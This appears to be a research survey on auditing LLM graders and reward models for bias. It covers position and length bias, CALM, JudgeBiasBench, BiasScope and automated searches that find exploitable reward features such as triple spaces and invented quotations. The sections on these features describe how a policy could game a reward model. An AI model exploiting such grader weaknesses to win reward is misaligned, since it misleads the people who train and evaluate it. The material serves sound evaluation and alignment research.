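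score = 0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ)

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The gap between them shrinks, but their order stays the same because the grader's error rates are the same for both. Suppose instead that model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%, and the grader still accepts 90% of right answers but accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's. A then scores 72% and B scores 76%, so the less accurate model gets the higher score.

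Such breakdowns need many labels. Among 100 labelled answers from B, only about 35 are wrong, so the estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points. Labels can also leave out reasonable ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that an item can have several reasonable ratings, but most labelling tasks force raters to choose one. A grader that chooses another then appears wrong.

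### Repeated grading and swapped order

Grading the same answers several times measures the grader's noise, which every later step needs as a baseline. *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes graders that rate the same answer differently from one run to the next. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which graders repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Repeats should also fall on different days, because Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that the results of an identical test changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next.

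Developers should look at both how often a swap changes the grader's verdict and how often the answer shown first wins. Suppose a grader judges 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 20. If it picked the first answer both times in 18 of those pairs and the second answer both times in 2, the first answer won 58% of all 200 comparisons, which suggests a preference for the first position. If the split was 10 and 10, the first answer won 50%, and the changes may be noise. Comparing the 20% with the rate of changed verdicts when pairs are repeated in the same order shows how much of it the swap caused.

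### Answers with a known score

Some answers can be labeled without an expert. An empty answer, an answer to a different question and an answer that only praises itself should all fail. The set should also contain good answers, because a grader that fails everything would get a perfect score on a set of only bad ones.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes such a check at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers. Its 21 graders flag problems with student safety, tone, teaching value and structure. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each grader and raised a flag only when several runs all failed the same output. These changes increased the share of correct flags to 49%, but they could also have made the graders miss real problems. The team therefore tested the graders on synthetic, egregious failures,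 and all 21 caught every one. The test doesn't show how many subtler failures they miss.

Developers can make harder cases by damaging good answers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts from reference answers and damages each one in five ways: cutting the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or adding repeated sentences at the end. The original should win every time, so nobody has to label the pairs. Adding repeated sentences also tests for a length preference, because it makes the worse answer longer.

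KC tried this on one small grader, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with 10 reference answers in each of four languages. The grader preferred the original in 83.5% of its decisions in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, its verdicts matched across the two orders only 48% of the time. It chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones, but each set of 40 comparisons came from just 10 answers, so the difference may not be real.

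The method works only if the damage makes the answer worse. Changing numbers has no effect on an answer that contains none, and a shuffled list of tips may be as good as the original. One of the rules for removing names looks for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic scripts do not have. In such cases, the two answers may be nearly identical, and a grader is right to call them equal. KC also acknowledges that the tests do not cover subtle damage, such as a small factual error in fluent text.

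### A worked test of one feature

Counterfactual pairs are the most direct test of a preference. Suppose a developer suspects that a grader favours bold text. A rewriting model adds bold text to 400 answers, each to a different question, and the grader compares every new version with its original. It picks the bold version in 232 pairs, or 58%.

If the grader were indifferent, each pair would be a coin toss, and the share would have a standard error of

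√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The result is 8 points above 50%, so

z = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.025 = 3.2

An indifferent grader would land at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 0.14% of the time.

If a developer tests 20 features, and the tests are independent and use the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for a grader with no preferences. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by 20, to 0.25%, which corresponds to a z of about 3.02. The 58% result meets this threshold. A result of 55%, with a z of 2.0 and a p-value of 4.6%, would count as a finding if bold text were the only feature tested, but not if it were one of 20.

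A non-significant result would not rule out a preference for bold text. If the grader picks the bold version 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal, bold text is worth about 35 Elo points, enough to reverse the order of many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The developer would need about 1,500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting such a preference after the correction.

The calculation also assumes 400 separate pairs. If the grader instead judges 200 pairs in both orders, the 400 verdicts are not independent, because it will often pick the same response both times. In the worst case, the standard error is 3.5 points and the z for 58% falls to 2.3, which is not significant after the correction.

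For graders that give a single score, the developer measures the average change in the score instead. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this for an automated system that scores short answers about teamwork and similar skills from 1 to 5. They first used simulations to choose the sample size, then scored 545 student answers with and without added text. An effect size of 1 is a shift of one standard deviation, or a little over one point.

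| Text added to the answer | Average length (words) | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | – | – |
| A statement of the skill tested | 62 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |
| A summary of the scenario | 96 | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.09 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107 | −0.24 | −0.33 to −0.16 |

The summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer, but the narrow interval rules out an effect on scores larger than about a tenth of a point. This is much stronger evidence of indifference than a non-significant result alone. The stock phrase raised scores slightly, possibly because the rubric rewards respectful behaviour.

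### When the rewrite changes something else

The main threat to a counterfactual test, as noted earlier, is that the rewrite changes more than the intended feature. Several checks help:

- **Measure the side effects.** A program can compare the length, headings and vocabulary of the two versions. Pairs that differ too much can then go.
- **Edit in both directions.** The rewriting model adds bold text to plain answers and removes it from bold ones. If the grader likes bold text, the bold version will win in both sets. If it likes the rewriting model's wording, the rewritten version will win in both.
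- **Include a dummy edit.** The rewriting model makes a change of similar size that does not involve the feature. Any shift in the verdicts then measures the effect of rewriting in general.
- **Check the quality.** People or a strong model confirm that the better answer is still the better one.

The quality check can itself introduce bias. For JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite pairs of answers, and kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred. Between 291 and 397 of every 500 pairs passed. Some pairs failed for reasons other than faulty rewriting, since strong models often disagree with the human labels even on unaltered pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 20–26% of them in the parts of the benchmark that had no such check. The check also removes pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the benchmark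 probably understates any preference that a grader shares with that model.

Self-preference needs a different check, the swap for another model's equally wrong answer described earlier.

### CALM

Ready-made test suites save developers from building every pair themselves. CALM, which Ye and colleagues released in 2024, covers twelve types of bias. A language model alters the answers or the prompt, for instance by giving an answer a frustrated tone or stating that 90% of people prefer one of the two answers. For most types, the main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration. The consistency rate is the share that stay the same when the grader repeats the test with nothing altered. The table shows results for three of the six graders tested, all now obsolete.

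| Alteration | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (consistency rate) | 85.6% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Names of the models that wrote the answers | 85.8% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Group identity of an author | 85.5% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Made-up citation | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.5% |
| Irrelevant remark about an author | 72.9% | 79.0% | 87.8% |
| Claim that most people prefer one answer | 63.8% | 79.1% | 61.0% |

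The first row, a plain repeat, is the baseline for the others. GPT-4 Turbo changed 14% of its verdicts when the prompt named the models, but this is not evidence of a bias because it changed just as many when nothing was different. The claimed majority did have an effect, changing 39% of Claude 3.5's verdicts compared with 8.5% in a plain repeat.

A robustness rate doesn't show which way verdicts changed, however, and it doesn't use gold labels, so a changed verdict may be a correction. Some changes may also be reasonable. Emotional rewriting changed 34% of Claude 3.5's verdicts on factual questions, but a human marker might also dislike CALM's example of a frustrated answer, which describes a decimal comparison as revealing "the cruelty of reality". Zhou and colleagues object that one of CALM's twelve bias types, overlooking a logical fallacy, is an error rather than a bias.

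### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench (2026) addresses some of these problems by starting from pairs with human preferences. In most tests that alter the text, the rewriting model adds the suspect feature to the worse answer and removes it from the better one, so a biased grader should switch to the wrong answer. The main measure is the bias-sensitivity rate:

BSR = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all verdicts that were correct before it

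Zhou and colleagues tested reward models as well as prompted graders, some of them general models and others specially trained for grading. Reward models see one answer at a time, so the tests of answer order, a claimed majority and a phrase inserted between the answers do not apply to them. Their overall rates therefore average nine tests instead of twelve.

| Grader | Type | Accuracy before the change | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy (points) |
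|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted, general | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted, general | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Prompted, trained to grade | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | −14.2 |

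The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, but the second was twice as sensitive to the added features.

The BSR can also exaggerate a grader's bias, because it counts verdicts that changed from right to wrong but not the many that changed from wrong to right. For the Skywork model, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Even an unbiased grader would have a BSR above zero if its verdicts varied between runs. The net change in accuracy is a useful second figure, although opposite preferences could cancel out when it is averaged over many features.

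Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models with a grading prompt are more robust than specialised graders, and that reward models are especially sensitive to statements of gender and race. But the strongest general models were much larger than the reward models, so size may explain part of this. Where both types share a base model, the reward model is more robust. The race test puts a sentence such as "I am black" in front of the better answer. On this test, Qwen3-8B with a prompt had a BSR of 29.5%, and the Skywork reward model built on it had 18.0%. A grader may mark the answer down because the added sentence is irrelevant. Testing a neutral sentence such as "I am left-handed" would show how much of the effect comes from race.

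### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises a three-part method for auditing model graders that Google published in October 2026. The first part is to grade the same output repeatedly, since large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The second is to compare the grader's verdicts with those of experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient grader looks accurate when most test items are valid. The third is to use several graders. Each can score a single criterion, so that neat formatting does not raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models can score the same output to show where they disagree.

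Google's method covers noise and leniency well, but its first and third parts could miss a steady preference for markdown that all the models share. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated, since their agreement adds little evidence. Google's method also includes warnings about length and order, but none of its three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, changes one feature at a time, so a developer who follows it would still need counterfactual pairs.

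### What a pass means

Passing an audit rules out only preferences large enough for the sample to detect, and only for the features, tasks and contestants tested. Walsh and Ivan's scoring system passed most of its tests, including those with spelling errors in up to about 30% of characters. This is good evidence about padding and spelling in short answers to 30 questions, but not about bullet points or essays. The company that built the system also ran the audit.

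The developer is testing the rubric as well as the grader, because a grader that passes with five criteria may fail with fifty. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that graders become more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that an answer about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the same answer against a long document containing the rule.

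Models added to a benchmark after the audit can write answers with features that were rare in the audited answers. In training, an audit of the starting model's answers does not cover what the policy writes 500 steps later, so the developer has to repeat the audit on fresh answers during the run.

Finally, a passing result applies only to the model version tested, since even closely related models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed widely in their order preference. A developer who replaces the grader with a newer or cheaper version has to run the audit again, even if the prompt and rubric stay the same.

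## Searching for preferences nobody has named

An auditor can build counterfactual pairs only for features that someone has thought of. Zhou and colleagues, for example, chose JudgeBiasBench's 12 types of bias before testing any grader. A grader could pass all 12 tests and still give extra credit for a feature nobody listed, as one of OpenAI's training rewards did for words about goblins. Exhaustive token search needs no list, but it works only for answers one token long. For longer answers, researchers have to guess which features a grader rewards and then test those guesses. Three projects from 2026 automate both steps.

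### Evolving the description of a bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy look for features that a reward model likes and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. They begin with prompts on one narrow topic, such as requests for opinions on politicians, and collect answers from six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The search then runs in a loop:

1. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, and proposes features that might explain the scores. The researchers reverse the rewards and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which steers the model towards features that look like faults. They don't mention reward models, because the model might then list biases it knows from the literature.
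2. A rewriting model adds each proposed feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude picks the better one.
4. The search keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both higher reward and stronger dislike from Claude.
5. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the loop returns to step 2.

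Each topic starts with 64 candidates, and four rounds of variations bring the total to 320. The researchers test the finalists on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies. They then remove duplicates and keep only the candidates they consider undesirable.

For Skywork-V2-8B, this left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. For 10 of the 17, the reward model significantly favoured the feature and Claude significantly disfavoured it on prompts that no earlier step had used. The table shows four of these 10 and two candidates that failed. The ranges cover the three rewriting models.

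| Feature added | Topic | Change in reward | Claude's win rate for the version with the feature | Held for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | Yes |
| Quotation from an official, with no source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | Yes |
| Claim to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | Yes |
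| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | No |
| Long bullet points instead of short lines | Ideas for TikTok videos | +0.27 to +6.37 | 18–33% | No |

The last row shows why one rewriting model is not enough. GPT-5 mini's long bullet points raised the reward by 6.37, more than any other feature in the study, but the other two rewriters' versions raised it by less than 1. The search used only GPT-5 mini until the final stages, so a candidate could get that far because of how that model writes.

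The evidence is also weaker for two of the ten confirmed features, encouraging a conspiracy believer to gather evidence and describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. A feature counted as confirmed if at least two rewriters showed the higher reward and at least two, not necessarily the same ones, showed Claude's dislike. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites showed both for these two features.

### Triple spaces and invented details

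The search reached triple spaces by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, and the language model proposed typos as a feature. Its later variations led to spacing:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Claude's win rate for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
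| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward. They presumably survived because Claude disliked them more strongly than almost all the other candidates. A search that kept only features with a positive reward would have dropped them and might never have tried spacing. Comparing the original answers wouldn't have revealed the effect of triple spaces either, because none of those answers had them.

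When the researchers tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the reward clearly rose on 11 and clearly fell on 7. The change ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. The average over the 20 topics was +0.07, so an audit that mixed the topics evenly would have found almost no effect.

A policy that never writes triple spaces can't learn to exploit this preference. Invented details are a more practical worry, because language models already produce them. After the search found the unsourced quotations, the researchers suspected a broader preference and wrote their own description of it, which asked for specific but false details about a fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 (with a margin of 0.51), but the version with them had a win rate of only 0.156 with Claude. The researchers speculate that rewards like this may be one reason RLHF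 teaches models to be more convincing without being more accurate.

Some of the 2.52 bonus may arise because the reward model gives a higher score when almost any sentence is added to a bare refusal. Many of the original answers were short refusals, including eight of nine randomly chosen examples for three of the confirmed features. In one, the original answer declined to discuss a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added an invented editor saying "That's false." Adding a true but unhelpful sentence instead would show how much of the bonus depends on the invention.

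### Biases the search could miss

To see what the first step misses, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted biases. They used one reward model in both roles, adding a bonus for a chosen feature in one role and subtracting it in the other, with random noise to represent all other preferences. The planted features were section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure". The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when the feature was common but many answers still lacked it. Each setting had only ten runs, so the success rates are rough.

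The success under heavy noise is little evidence that the method can find odd features like triple spaces, which only the later rounds can reach. If the rewards barely reflect the planted feature, the model is probably proposing it for another reason, such as that headings and lists are obvious things to mention. The later rounds did seem to help. With 320 candidates in every case, five rounds found stronger and more varied biases than three rounds, and three did better than one, although the researchers ran each version only once.

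*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a later method that starts by explaining individual comparisons. The method produced six candidate mechanisms from 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B. These included preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers.

### BiasScope and the grader's mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in graders that compare two answers. It starts with seven known biases, such as length and appeals to authority. A second model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each RewardBench pair to add one of these biases, chosen at random. The grader then judges the pairs and explains its choices. Whenever it picks the worse answer, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth, and the teacher names the bias that this explanation seems to reveal.

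A grader's explanations are unreliable, but here they serve only as guesses that the next stage tests. The teacher adds each new bias to the worse answers in JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs have objective labels. If the grader's error rate rises, the bias goes on the list used to start the next round. The search stops after four rounds, or earlier if it finds nothing new.

Lai and colleagues ran this on seven open graders with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher. The number of biases they confirmed per grader ranged from 14 (for Qwen3-8B) to 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). The added biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

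The number of distinct preferences is probably much smaller than these counts suggest, because a bias is treated as confirmed if the error rate rises at all. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" qualified because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by more than that between rounds, from 36.6% to 37.1%. When a rewrite has no real effect, the error rate will still rise by chance about half the time, and the bias will be counted as confirmed.

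The names also overlap. Qwen3-8B's list includes length, elaboration, explanation and information as separate biases. Qwen2.5-1.5B's list has one bias towards complex answers and another towards simple ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the wrong answer on 48.6% of the unaltered pairs, so many of its explanations may have been justifications for guesses.

To check whether length explained the results, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length and tested two graders on RewardBench:

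| Worse answer in each pair | Error rate, Llama 3.1 8B | Error rate, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| With various biases added | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| With various biases added, then cut | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| With only length added, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |

They conclude that length is not the main cause, because errors stayed above the original rate after the cut. But the cut removed most of the increase. It also left some answers unfinished, which makes bad answers easier to spot, so the last row is a better baseline than the first. Against that baseline, the other biases still add 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral, much less than the increase of about 20 points before the cut.

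The method can also give false reassurance. In a separate run, the starting list contained five social biases, including gender and racial stereotypes, and the search found almost no others. Lai and colleagues suggest that graders are largely unaffected by social biases. But the search drops any candidate already on the list, so it could not have reported those five.

### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used ten of the biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark. They made ten altered versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly whichever answer came first. Four researchers checked these and removed 163 pairs in which the two answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178.

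| Grader | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Three of these five graders, all now superseded, were wrong more than half the time. GPT-4o did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so it was systematically choosing the wrong answer. The result also suggests that a search that takes little compute on a small model can find weaknesses that much larger models share.

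The error rates describe the hardest cases, though, because the benchmark includes only altered pairs that Qwen3-32B had judged incorrectly, which excluded 78% of them. Some of the included pairs may have been difficult before anyone altered them. Comparing JudgeBench-Pro with the whole of JudgeBench therefore mixes the effects of difficulty and bias, and the unaltered versions of the same pairs would be a fairer baseline.

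### Finding concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. This limit tends to produce features that a person can describe in words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to explain human preference data, and *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied them to model graders.

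Wedgwood and colleagues took 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already voted on, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged the same pairs. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An autoencoder learned 32 features from the difference between the two lists in each pair, so each feature represents a way one answer can differ from another. GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs where it was strongest, and GPT-5 mini tested the description on 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.

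For each feature, the researchers fitted the formula

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(α + β × D + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the logistic function, and D is 1 if the feature points towards answer 1 and 0 if it points towards answer 2. The feature's effect is the average change in this probability when D goes from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated it once from each grader's verdicts and once from the human votes, and compared the two.

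| What graders favoured more than people did | Graders | Comparison with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete structures and measurable processes, over flexibility and uncertainty | All three | Graders favoured them, people disfavoured them |
| Empathy and emotions, over personal growth and resilience | All three | Both favoured them, graders by at least 7 points more |
| Refusing harmful or inappropriate requests | GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 6 points more than people |
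| Long, formal academic advice | GPT-5.1 | Reddit users preferred shorter, informal advice |
| Clarifying facts and formal processes, over suggesting lawsuits or surveillance | GPT-5.1 | About 16 points more than Reddit users |

The last two rows come from 10,418 pairs of comments on two Reddit forums and should be treated with more caution. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, whereas it agreed with people 70% of the time in the main dataset. The vote labels may have been reversed, which would turn 70% agreement into 30%, so this should be checked. Reddit users also seemed to favour automated comments that linked to outside resources, which is odd and would fit a reversal. A reversal would not change GPT-5.1's preferences, only how they compare with people's. Alternatively, Reddit users may simply vote for different qualities,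 such as humour.

These results are correlations, even in the main dataset. The formula controls only for length, so if concrete answers also tend to be better organised, it can't show which quality the graders liked. Comparing the graders with people helps a little, because a difference in quality that everyone could see should have affected the human votes too.

The features also explain only part of the graders' behaviour. They scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the verdicts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Networks trained directly on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their features had descriptions that passed the test. Much of what drives the verdicts can therefore be predicted from the text but has not yet been named.

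GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. The feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people did not. Part of this apparent self-preference may therefore come from a standard for when to refuse that GPT-5.1 shares with other OpenAI models.

### The three methods compared

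| | Evolutionary search | BiasScope | Concept discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Scores for any text the auditor submits | Verdicts and explanations for altered answers | Verdicts on existing answers |
| Main cost | Rewrites and verdicts from a strong grader for hundreds of candidates | A rewritten test set for every candidate | One verdict per pair from each grader |
| Protection against false positives | Fresh prompts, three rewriters, correction for multiple tests | Almost none, since any rise in errors counts | A test of each description, and a 90% interval for each effect |
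| Cause or correlation | Cause, if the rewrite changes only the feature | Effect of the whole rewrite | Correlation |
| Standard of comparison | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Objective labels | Human votes |

None of the three methods needs access to a grader's parameters. Concept discovery is the cheapest to apply to an existing benchmark because the verdicts often exist already, but it can't find a feature that no answer in the benchmark contains. The other two methods can produce answers with such features, but the cost of doing so limited both studies. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy studied only one family of reward models, and Lai and colleagues ran their full search only on open models.

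The methods could work in sequence. For instance, concept discovery could suggest that a grader gives concrete answers higher scores, and counterfactual pairs with a significance test could then show whether concreteness itself raises the score.

### When another model is the standard

The evolutionary search uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its standard, so it discards any feature that both Claude and the reward model favor, regardless of whether people like it. Bold text is a plausible example. Adding it raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 0.39 on a broad mixture of prompts and by 1.04 on how-to guides. In Soumik's tests, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown far more often than two human readers did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same preference, the search would treat bold text as an improvement.

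Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of the stronger grader to matter little, provided it is capable and broadly shares human values. They print example pairs so that readers can check that the features are undesirable. Readers can catch false positives this way, but not biases that the search discarded.

BiasScope and concept discovery have firmer standards, but they also rely on models for ideas. Qwen2.5-72B names BiasScope's biases, and GPT-5.1 describes the features that researchers then use to study GPT-5.1 itself. If these models treat a preference as normal, it may never be named. Models also helped settle ambiguous labels in JudgeBench-Pro, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were among the graders tested on it.

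How much this matters depends on how often strong models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. If two such models were each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 4.9%, so using one to check the other would miss roughly 60% of the other's errors.

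Using a grader from another company did not help. Frontier models from different providers had errors about as correlated (0.42) as those of Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a weaker model can be a more independent check, although it makes many more mistakes.

Wrong labels may explain some of the overlap, because accurate graders will all appear to err when the label is wrong. If 3% of labels are wrong and two graders independently misjudge 5% of pairs, their apparent errors correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed their results, but they tested this on much less accurate graders, whose own errors would hide the effect.

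A different kind of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models from two vendors. It lists three possible causes that its data can't separate: shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters. Adding graders also gives less protection than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent graders would.

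### What human labels add

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows what comparisons between models can miss. Five graders and three people per item scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two graders, between two people, and between a grader and a person.

| Criterion | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person |
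|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, which is checkable | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The last column shows that, on the first two criteria, the graders partly agree on something that people don't share, even though they look about as consistent as people in the first column. The gap is much smaller on task quality, where raters could check the answer against stated requirements. The size of the gap may be different in other settings, because the graders, which included the old GPT-4, may be weaker in these languages than in English.

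Human labels are expensive, but an auditor doesn't need many to look for shared preferences. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate how accurate graders are and which mistakes they share. In an evolutionary search, the labels would be most useful for testing the features that both models favor, which the search normally discards. With 100 counterfactual pairs for one feature, the human result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a feature people are indifferent to from one they choose 80% of the time.

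However, the pairs have to contain the feature. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express, and votes on ordinary answers can't measure anyone's view of triple spaces. People also need time and sources to judge some features fairly. An invented quotation, for example, looks like good evidence to anyone who doesn't check it.

When graders' preferences differ from people's, researchers still have to judge whether developers intended the difference. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, favoured refusals of harmful requests more than human voters did, and their developers may well have intended that.

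## Correcting a biased grader, and the limits of correction

A developer who finds an unintended preference can change the grading task, add more graders or adjust the scores afterwards. Rewording the prompt is the easiest change, but it is unreliable. Soumik's most successful prompt raised agreement with people but left the strongest preferences for markdown in place. Better evidence supports giving the grader an official answer.

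### Grading against an official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested how much a grade depends on the model that gives it. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. A blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, which examiners had published for 16 of the questions, served as checks. Both models then graded all eight sheets three times at each effort level, giving 3,456 verdicts. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper models.

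Across the six written sheets, the answer explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, the grader 0.2%, and the combination of answer and grader 4.3%. The 0.2% measures only leniency, which is how far each grader's average is above or below the others'. A preference raises the scores of some answers and not others, so a preference that the graders did not share would appear in the 4.3%. If they all shared it, it would be part of the 95.6% and could not be told apart from quality. The 95.6% also includes the difference between easy and hard questions, which doesn't help to rank models.

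The study therefore looked for a preference for longer answers and a preference for answers from the grader's own model family, and found neither. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the grader. But Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same on average (0.875 of full marks against 0.868), which suggests that longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more of what was asked. This isn't conclusive, because a bonus for length could have made up for weaker answers from Sonnet, and the study tested no counterfactual pairs. A family preference would have made Sonnet's lead over Luna larger under Sonnet's graders, but the lead was 0.003 under Sonnet's graders and 0.012 under Luna's.

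A further experiment on 12 of the questions removed the grading guidance in stages. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between graders. Reliability was 0.880 when graders had the official answer and the criteria, and 0.888 when they had only the official answer. When they had neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

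How much removing the official answer hurt grading depended on the question. On a mathematics question and one civics question, which the graders could work out for themselves, they still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of what it had been. Reasoning effort also mattered more without the official answer. The official answer therefore seems to supply knowledge that the grader lacks, and a grader without that knowledge is most likely to rely on length or tone. The study doesn't report whether the length and family preferences appeared at this stage, which would have been the most direct test of the remedy.

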